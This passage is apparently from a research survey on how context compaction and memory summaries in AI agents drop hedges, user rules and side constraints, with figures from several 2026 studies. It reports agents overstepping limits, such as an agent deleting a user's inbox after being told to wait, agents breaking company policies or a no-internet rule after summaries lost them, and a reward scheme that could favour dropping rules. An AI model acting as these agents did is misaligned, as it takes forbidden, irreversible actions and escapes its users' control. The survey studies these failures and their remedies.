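| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

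When writing news, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, but it did the opposite with radiology reports. So whether a model tends to add or remove hedges can depend on the kind of text.

Working on whole documents is closer to what a compactor does. When the five main models paraphrased, simplified or summarized full academic abstracts, they raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues consider this result initial evidence because they did not check the judge against human judgments for whole documents.

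Each model also paraphrased its own output five times. Most of the change to scientific findings happened in the first rewrite, but the change to radiology sentences kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain than the original rose from 20 to 40 percent. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty, so the model may have had more to remove in later rounds. If so, a heavily qualified aim would probably also keep changing with repeated rewrites. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which tested repeated translation and rephrasing, also found that small changes can accumulate into a steady drift from the source.

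Adjusting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, does not reliably keep summaries from overstating their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overgeneralizing were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0 than at 1, mostly toward greater certainty.

Instructions helped more in the newer study, where telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. When the instructions covered certainty, models raised it about as often as they lowered it. That removes most of the overall bias, but a rewrite could still drop a particular "might".

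### Hedges in agent memory

Experiments on memory systems are closer to an agent with aims, though they mostly use facts about people. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both always rewrote it as a flat statement that she was an administrator, while a store that kept the conversation word for word never did.

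Kwon then put different versions of the false claim into the prompts of five models deciding on Alice's access requests. With "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. With "Alice is *probably* an admin", the rate fell to between 0 and 40 percent. Attributing the unhedged claim to a user made little difference for four of the five models. This suggests that restoring "might" to a note would help more than restoring the speaker's name. "The agent guessed" contains both a source and a hedge, so it may work better than an attribution alone.

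This can cause trouble even without an attacker. In another test, Alice really was promoted and later lost her access, but the memory system never received the session in which she lost it. Both products stored the promotion as an unqualified fact. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem, though there were only 16 requests per product. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the note and the agent granted none of the requests.

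A summary can lose a time limit when a verb changes form. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* compared pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model writing the note rewrote the first form as a plain present-tense fact and left the second unchanged. It never did the opposite. Mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, though it usually kept a date. With a different model writing the notes, it added "currently" to 16 statements that had no time marker.

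The verb form affected how some models acted when they later read the notes. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user for 64 percent of the "works" notes and 40 percent of the "is working" notes. Kimi K2.6 did so more often for the "is working" notes, and the behavior of several models did not differ between the two. If the wording of an aim changed in the same way, from "the agent is holding back batches" to "the agent holds back batches", some models would treat it as a settled practice.

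Losing conditions or scope matters most when a note records what an agent is allowed to do. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, counts it as an error when a system stores a conditional behavior as unconditional. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes "privilege drift", in which a permission granted for one purpose gradually extends to another. It found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests how an agent's own memory can misrepresent changing permissions and restrictions, and how this can lead to unauthorized actions.

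### Plans that look like facts

A summary can also fail to distinguish what happened from what the compactor suggests doing next. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries mix results returned by the agent's tools with plans written by the compactor, and the agent cannot tell the two apart after compaction.

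The researchers examined 667 summaries written by OpenClaw's compactor while GPT-5.6 Luna worked on simulated app tasks. They counted an entry as unsupported if neither a tool's output nor the previous summary established it.

| Section of the summary | Unsupported entries |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

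These figures are upper bounds, because the automatic judge sometimes rejected supported entries. The judge also did not count the task instruction as a source, so it marked entries that only restated the task as unsupported. That probably explains much of the figure for user requests.

Of 35 failed runs, 29 failed because the agent carried out a specific summary entry, and only four of those entries had support. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no. The compactor wrote down a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to no.

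Min and Chen propose source-judged compaction, which adds a check after each summary:

1. The compactor writes its summary as usual.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and finds related passages in the tools' outputs.
3. A separate model called Jev estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
4. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest exactly as the compactor wrote them.

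The tests used app tasks (AppWorld) and office tasks (OfficeBench). The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary summary | With source judging | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 73.8 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

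The check improved reliability in all four settings, and on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna it recovered more than half of the loss from compaction. When the compactor's own model judged instead of Jev, the results were worse than with no check in three of the four settings.

Entries supported by a source were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones, at 92.2 percent versus 90.6 percent. The check also removed some useful restrictions, including one that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this limit from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

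The same thing could happen to the librarian's rule about rare books. In these experiments, the user gave one instruction, which always stayed visible. In a longer conversation, the program would also have to count earlier user messages as sources, which is untested. The entry "keep nightly report under fifty" might pass the check because the number comes from a real report. Once an entry has passed, the next check can treat the previous summary as its source.

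However, only 20.5 percent of unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries after they first appeared. Supported ones disappeared almost as quickly. The compactor kept writing new unsupported ones, so each summary still contained about four.

Some programs warn the agent instead of editing the summary. Hermes-Agent tells the model to treat the summary as background, not as active instructions. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, Claude Code warns the agent that the summary may be out of date and tells it where to find the full transcript. The agent can recover a missing qualifier by checking the transcript, but it needs some reason to look there.

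### Brevity bias and context collapse

Repeated rewriting can remove much more than qualifiers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two related problems. The first, brevity bias, is the tendency of automatic prompt-improvement methods to settle on short, generic instructions. In an earlier study the paper cites, a method for generating software tests kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction applies to almost any project and leaves out whatever was specific to the one being tested.

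Context collapse is more sudden. It can happen when a model rewrites its entire store of lessons at every step. The example comes from AppWorld, with a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet:

| Point in the run | Length of stored context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No stored lessons | | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A single rewrite cut the context to less than 1 percent of its length, and the agent then did worse than it would have without any stored lessons. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such collapse happens.

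A collapse would affect both assigned and stray aims. About 90 words would leave room for the catalogue agent's main task and perhaps a line about the nightly report, but probably not for the conditions on either. A stray aim that had received little attention could easily disappear.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues propose to fix this by storing lessons as separate numbered items. A model suggests small additions, and an ordinary program merges them without rewriting the rest. Their full method improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6 percent over strong alternatives. Such a store would also preserve the wording of a stray aim, including any "might" or "for now" that came with it.

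### Ways to keep a qualifier

The form of a note affects whether a summary keeps its qualifiers. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways. One version put the source and certainty in parentheses after the claim, and the other put them in labeled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each version together with unrelated notes.

| Model | Kept the status with parentheses | Kept the status with labeled fields |
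|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

A replication on Haiku, with 60 new claims and a prediction that Kwon registered in advance, produced almost the same advantage, 15.6 percentage points. Making the note longer without making the status clearer did not help. These tests used very tight limits, such as 25 words for eight notes, and the benefit was small when there was more room. Labeled fields also did poorly on claims whose sources disagreed, because each field had room for only one answer. That could be a problem for the catalogue agent if the librarian and the curator gave different instructions.

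*MIRAGE* (2026) tested personal assistants that work with both text and images. Adding a citation to each fact in a compaction summary improved attribution for some models, but did not reliably make their answers better grounded in the evidence.

Keeping the user's exact words is another option. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, GLM-5.2 behaved almost the same with free-text notes whether the user had said "works" or "is working", but the difference returned when the records included the original sentence. An instruction to preserve tense was less dependable, eliminating the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B but worsening it for GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-2-32B.

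It is safer to write a time limit as a specific end date than as "for now". Explicit end dates survived in all three memory systems the paper tested. But the models that respected such dates could see when the note was written and could answer "unknown". In a different task without those aids, models still used 59 or 60 of 60 expired facts, so a date can survive every summary without affecting what the agent does.

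## What does context compaction keep, and what does it drop?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, gave an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, access to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting messages without asking.

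On his blog, software developer Simon Willison quoted Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Screenshots show the agent executing commands while Yue typed "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW"; she had to run to the computer.

Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes hundreds of emails, some of them archived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* notes that the compaction explanation is Yue's own. That explanation covers only part of what happened, because her messages telling the agent to stop were new and compaction probably hadn't removed them.

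### A laboratory version of the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user asked the agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The deletion tool had no confirmation step, so this instruction was the only safeguard. A scripted user kept replying "keep going" and never approved anything. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it with OpenClaw's compaction prompt, and the agent continued from the summary.

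| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

Compaction kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37 percent). In one session, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

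The sample is effectively smaller than 100 sessions, because the sessions branched from only 20 histories, each continued with five phrasings of "keep going". The 13 deletions in the last row show that an agent can break a rule it has just read. One agent wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same turn.

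### Violations with and without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent worked through routine tasks until its history was compacted, then received a request that conflicted with the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the count of violations didn't depend on another model's judgment.

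With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 47 percent when no rule had been stated, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Rates after compaction ranged from 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to zero for GLM-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19 percent. Each model's rate comes from only 27 sessions, but a larger run with five of the models found a similar overall increase of 37 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 43).

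Agents broke the rule in 38 percent of the 315 sessions where the summary dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. These totals include some sessions in which Chen deliberately manipulated the compaction step.

An agent might forget a rule in a long history even without compaction, so Chen tested this with GLM-5.1. The model never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 percent of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced the rate to zero. However, 5,900 tokens is very short for an agent, so the test doesn't rule out forgetting in longer histories.

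The kind of rule made a large difference:

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Email no one outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports through the approved channel | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only in the approved region | 33 |
| Never delete a production database | 14 |
| Never read a secret access key | 10 |
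| Never disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Never disable audit logging | 0 |

The first five are company policies, with an average increase of 50 points, and the other four are general safety norms, with an average increase of 6. Models often refuse to violate such norms even when nobody mentions them, because they learned to refuse in training. Company policies exist only as text in the context. The same is true of the librarian's rule about rare books, since a model couldn't have learned in training that a curator hasn't finished checking certain records.

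The way a rule reached the agent also affected how often the agent broke it after compaction. Chen delivered the same policies through four channels and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They didn't rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which many agent programs don't compact.

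Shorter summaries dropped the rule more often. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept it fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main tests also used tight limits, so 30 percent is probably a high estimate for products that allow long summaries. But GLM-5.1, which had no violations in the main test, had them in 14 of 20 sessions with LangMem's summarizer.

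### How often do summaries keep a side constraint?

Violations depend on what the agent is asked, so Wang and colleagues also measured retention directly with a test set called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as giving measurements in metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder, and added each one to 50 long histories from each of three sources. In the standard test, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, followed by about 100,000 tokens of other text. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether the summary still stated the constraint, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases compared.

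On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints. The table shows part of the range behind that average:

| Compactor | Tool-using agents | Web research | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
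| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini was tested on longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and in fewer trials, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. The 17 percent average also includes two methods that don't write summaries, and without them it rises to about 23 percent. Because results ranged from 0 to 98 percent, the average for this mix of compactors and histories doesn't predict what any one agent will do.

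Ordinary chat was hardest for most compactors, perhaps because Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. Even a careful person might assume that a request from the first conversation had expired by the last. But the open models kept no more than 19.6 percent of constraints in the web-research histories, which were single continuous sessions, so joining conversations can't be the whole explanation.

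The constraint's position in the history had a large effect on retention. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, retention for tool-using agents was 36 percent when the constraint came in the first user message, 57 percent in the middle and 80 percent in the last message before compaction. Halving the history raised retention from the first message to 59 percent and left retention from the last message almost unchanged. At 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 percent.

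Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive compaction. Starting the sentence with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24.4 to 38.3 percent in the same setting. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, but few people would repeat a rule that many times.

An uncompacted history offered no guarantee either. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely and use tools:

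| What the model could read | Followed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Compacted history | 31.8% |
| Compacted history, with the constraint repeated after it | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect, but even when the constraint was still in the text, a quarter of the answers did not follow it. Chen's results with full histories were perfect, most likely because those histories were much shorter. An agent that compacts early and then repeats the constraints could do better than one that keeps its full history.

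### Losses over repeated compactions

An agent that works for days may compact its history dozens of times, and each new summary draws on the previous one. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through this process. Their agents rebuilt existing software from scratch, using only a runnable copy and its documentation. The agents read the rules once, at the start: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation.

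On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth was missing 1.93, and the thirtieth was missing 2.65. Once a summary left out a rule, nothing in the agent's text restated it, so the losses accumulated.

The models differed greatly, although they all used the same agent program and the same prompt:

| Model | Rules kept per summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
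| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% | 80% |

Some of the rise over time may come from these differences between models. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models compacted about 15 and 28 times per run, while Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times. The averages for later summaries therefore come mostly from the models that lose more rules from the start.

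Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, avoided this problem by putting the same texts through every round. They took 20 instruction files for coding agents from public software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact them with Claude Code's compaction command, halving the length each time. The prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules were left, and after five, 10 percent were left.

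If every round had kept 53 percent of the remaining rules, only about 4 percent would have survived all five. After the first round, however, the share kept rose to about 66 percent per round. Perhaps some rules are worded so plainly that a model tends to keep them.

These figures are uncertain, partly because a program cut off any summary that ran over its limit before scoring it. Some rules the model had written down may have been lost that way. The scoring also relied on key words, and human annotators were stricter, particularly when a rule survived without an important qualifier. But the paper's limitations section gives 19 to 42 percent for a single round across four model families, which is lower than the 53 percent in the main results.

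Chen measured the effect on behavior. Violations rose from zero with no compaction to 78 percent after four rounds.

### Tasks survive better than side constraints

Losing most of the rules hardly affected how well the agents did their work. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three sets of long tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one set of tasks, recreating published AI research, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted most often.

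An agent can usually recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but it can recover a prohibition this way only if someone put it in a file. GPT-5.4's summaries missed more than half of the rules, yet were close to perfect when judged by task performance alone.

The best comparison between kinds of instruction comes from real use. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. A model then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. Overall, 81 percent survived, but the losses were uneven:

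| Kind of instruction | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning in a certain situation | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Exclusion | Don't touch a certain part of the code | 36.8% |

Summaries lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. When a model from a different company judged the summaries, the overall loss rate was higher (24.5 percent instead of 19 percent), but the gap between descriptions of what to build and the other two kinds was the same. The categories are fairly small, with only 39 instructions about how to work, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

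If these rates applied independently at every compaction, five compactions would leave 73 percent of the feature requirements and 10 percent of the exclusions. The librarian's rule about rare books would count as an exclusion.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 83 percent of step-by-step procedures in the instruction files survived the first round, compared with 53 percent of safety rules. In CONPACT, instructions about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, had the lowest retention of five types of constraint. Even the best-preserved type, preferences between equally good options, averaged only 36 percent retention with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt.

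Compaction easily drops some safety rules because they are worded as facts. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out a whole class of drugs. In a medical test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 81 percent of drug-safety constraints, and most of those it lost were warnings written as plain statements. The agent still chose correctly in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 96.5 percent with the full text.

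### Why 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

Wang et al. and Salle et al. seem to disagree sharply about how many constraints survive compaction, probably mostly because their tests differ in four ways.

For compaction, CONPACT mainly used open models and simple truncation, while the 81 percent figure comes from summaries that Claude Code produced in real use. The choice of model alone can account for a gap of this size, since retention in the software-rebuilding runs ranged from 9 to 83 percent when only the model changed.

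The histories also differed. Two of CONPACT's three sources consisted of separate sessions joined together, so the constraint often had little to do with the text that followed it. In the Claude Code sessions, people gave constraints about the project they were working on, so a summary of that project would naturally mention many of them.

In CONPACT's standard test, the constraint appeared once, at the start. Real users can mention a constraint at any point and repeat it when the agent slips. Salle and colleagues didn't measure how often users do either, but CONPACT's results show that later placement and repetition help.

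The studies also counted different things. More than a third of the constraints from the Claude Code sessions were feature requirements, and excluding them lowers the survival rate to about 74 percent. The judge in that study counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, whereas CONPACT's judge looked for a stated instruction.

Retention can be low even with real histories. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in software issue reports, using the coding sessions that addressed those reports. No compactor kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. They all came at the start of the session, and many were probably exclusions, because the researchers found most of them by searching for words such as "don't" and "never". The lower estimate is the better guide for an agent that works alone from one opening message and compacts with a weaker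 model, but it is probably too pessimistic for a person working closely with a current coding agent.

### Why rules drop out

Most of these researchers favor the explanation that models write summaries to continue the task. A model can follow Anthropic's default summary prompt in full without mentioning what it must not do. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue and may drop the rules, which it needs only to continue correctly. Chen adds that a standing policy is usually old by the time of compaction and competes for space with current work.

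*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in terms of what summaries normally contain. People and models report progress in positive terms, listing what they have finished, what remains, and what could come next. A prohibition describes none of these, so a summary can omit it and still read as complete, with nothing in the text to show the agent that a rule is missing.

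Instructing the model to keep constraints only partly prevents their loss. Salle and colleagues prompted the model to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist", and OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for them. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint from the user, retention in ordinary chat rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3, another open model. Most constraints were still left out. Keeping rules in a separate list, outside the summary, worked much better.

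A second explanation is distance from the summary prompt, which comes at the end of the history. Models seem to follow the prompt better for text close to it. This fits the effects of position and length in CONPACT. It could also explain part of the asymmetry, because people often state rules at the beginning and discuss features throughout. Placing a feature requirement and an exclusion at the same point in the same history would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did this.

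Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it, so a missing rule might be a result of the violation instead of its cause.

### When does a missing rule lead to a violation?

A missing rule does no harm until the agent has an opportunity to break it. Ying and colleagues tested this with five models in simulated office and engineering tasks. They varied whether the agent could still read its restrictions and whether the environment included a tool for breaking them. The agent could always finish the task in an acceptable way.

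| Restrictions | Forbidden action available? | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 0% |
| Visible | Yes | 9.3% |
| Missing | No | 0% |
| Missing | Yes | 55.0% |

Adding pressure, such as a deadline, raised the overall rate by only about 3 percentage points. In ten other kinds of task, agents worked under high pressure with the restrictions missing and a forbidden action available, and they committed violations in 62 percent of sessions. Restoring only the restrictions reduced this to zero.

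The next comparison tested whether violations came from compaction itself or from losing the rules. On four of those tasks, agents committed no violations with the full history or with a summary that kept the rules. With a summary that left the rules out, they committed violations in 87 percent of sessions. The researchers removed the rules from these summaries themselves, so the 87 percent figure measures the effect of losing the rules, not how often compactors lose them. They also chose the four tasks for their high violation rates.

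The examples show another change that could have contributed to the violations. In one task, the operator asked the agent to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release and to wait for the release owner. The summary left out this prohibition and stated the objective as recovering the service, which broadened the task from preparing a plan to fixing the problem. Keeping the prohibition was enough to stop the agent even with the broader objective. Still, a summary that left out the prohibition but described the task accurately might have led to fewer violations. In the laboratory inbox example, a request for suggestions similarly became a job of deleting emails.

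Models also reacted differently to the same incomplete summary. In a content-moderation task, Tencent's hy4-preview asked the policy lead before suspending five accounts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended them immediately. Across the ten tasks, violation rates ranged from 30 percent for hy4-preview to 92 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. An agent that habitually checks before taking drastic steps is less likely to commit a violation after it loses the instruction to check.

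Evidence from longer and more realistic work is weaker. Salle and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking in their software-rebuilding runs began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why agents started to cheat. Their breakdown by model supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. But the GPT models nearly always broke rules only after the first compaction. Only 1 of 11 violating runs with GPT-5.4, and none of 10 with GPT-5.3-Codex, included an earlier violation.

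That timing doesn't prove that compaction caused the later violations, because the GPT models' summaries usually lacked most of the rules anyway. Salle and colleagues therefore compared rules missing from a summary with rules it preserved, leaving out runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a missing rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a preserved rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access, and agents didn't break the other two rules even when the summary omitted them.

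The Claude Code sessions gave a similar result. Half of the lost constraints never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did (29 percent), compared with 26 of 137 preserved constraints (19 percent). This difference could also be due to chance. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 280 relevant constraints in each group to reliably detect a gap of that size.

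## Does it matter who writes the summary?

In most coding agents, the model that does the work also summarizes it. A developer can instead give the job to a second model, leave it to the provider's compaction service, or write a program that copies certain text unchanged. The summary determines which instructions the agent still has afterward, so an agent that writes its own summary has some control over its later aims.

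### Who can read and edit the result

An agent's summary of its own work is usually ordinary text. Salle and colleagues had both the conversations and the summaries from real Claude Code sessions, so they could check what Claude Code had dropped. A developer who runs an open program such as OpenCode can also rewrite the summary prompt, or edit the summary before the agent continues. All of this also applies when a second model writes the summary, and the developer can choose that model too.

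Developers have less control when they use a provider's summarization service. Anthropic lets developers replace the summary prompt, but the default still didn't mention constraints when Wang and colleagues took it from the documentation in October 2026. OpenAI's summaries are encrypted, so a developer can't read them to check whether a rule is missing and would have to test the agent instead, for example by asking it what its instructions are.

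Fixed compaction rules are the easiest to inspect, because anyone with the code can predict what will survive. But they preserve an instruction only if it's in a position they keep. When Chen compared compaction methods, keeping only recent messages led to policy violations in 38 percent of sessions, compared with 26 percent for a model's summary. Keeping the oldest and newest messages led to none, because the policy was in the oldest one. If the librarian had added the rule about rare books at noon, that method could have lost it.

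### Three summarizers and three agents

The best evidence that the writer matters is an experiment in which Chen separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. The experiment used the five company policies from the main test. Each figure is the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the policy after compaction.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4 as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
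|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Averaged over the agents, the violation rate ranged from 9 percent with GLM's summaries to 60 percent with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summarizers, it ranged from 29 percent with Claude as the agent to 56 percent with DeepSeek. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent, which is a little too strong. The agent also made a difference, since with DeepSeek's summaries, the DeepSeek agent broke the policy in 14 sessions and the Claude agent in 5.

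GLM-5.1 looked like one of the safest agents in Chen's main test, but it broke the policy in more than half of its sessions when another model wrote the summary. Its good record came mostly from its own summaries. Agents did not generally do better with summaries they wrote themselves. Claude's violation rate, for example, was highest with its own summaries and lowest with GLM's.

Summarizing a session that contains a rule may even lead to more violations than never stating the rule. In the main test, DeepSeek-V4 broke rules in 59 percent of sessions after compaction, compared with 37 percent when nobody had given it a rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it. But each condition had only 27 sessions, so the difference could be due to chance.

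### Can a cheaper model do it?

Having a smaller model write the summaries can save money, but it makes some agents perform worse. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write summaries for three larger models that were recreating published AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as it did with its own summaries, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

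Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might explain why they worked well together. The test covered only three papers, with two runs on each. When the agents rebuilt existing software, the choice of summarizer made no significant difference, perhaps because they could recover most of what they needed from their files.

Having a different model write the summaries can also improve an agent's performance. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4.7-Flash fix software bugs and changed only the summarizer. The agent solved 50.5 percent of 200 tasks with its own summaries, 55.5 percent with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0 percent with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

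These are all task scores. They show that the summarizer affects how well an agent does its task, but a summarizer that improves the scores could still leave the agent's rules out of the summary.

### Training summaries on task success

The summarizers described so far mostly follow a prompt. CompactionRL makes summarizing part of a model's training:

1. The agent works on a coding task until it has room for fewer than 10,240 more tokens.
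2. It writes a summary and continues from that summary and its last two turns.
3. When the run ends, the agent earns a reward that depends only on whether it solved the task.
4. Training applies this one reward to everything the model wrote during the run, including the summaries.

Earlier parts of the run get less of the credit or blame. The method multiplies their training signal by (*γλ*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later parts, *γ* is 1 and *λ* is slightly below 1.

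Li and colleagues did not reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might miss the details that turn out to be useful. Their method raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate on the bug-fixing tasks from 59.8 to 66.4 percent. When they trained the model on compacted histories but not on its summaries, it reached 64.5 percent. Developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

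The reward favors keeping whatever helps the agent finish, which can include instructions. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Opus 5 rated how faithfully they preserved the task's requirements at 4.00, compared with 3.67 for a model trained without compaction. This result is modest but encouraging, though many requirements in a coding task describe what the finished program must do, so an agent that forgets one can lose its reward.

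Like any measure of task performance, the reward doesn't reflect side constraints that don't affect the outcome. Suppose the catalogue agent finishes the move on time in 90 percent of runs when its summary includes the rule about rare books, and in 95 percent when it doesn't. Training on that outcome would favor leaving the rule out. It would also favor including the target "keep nightly report under fifty" if that target happened to help.

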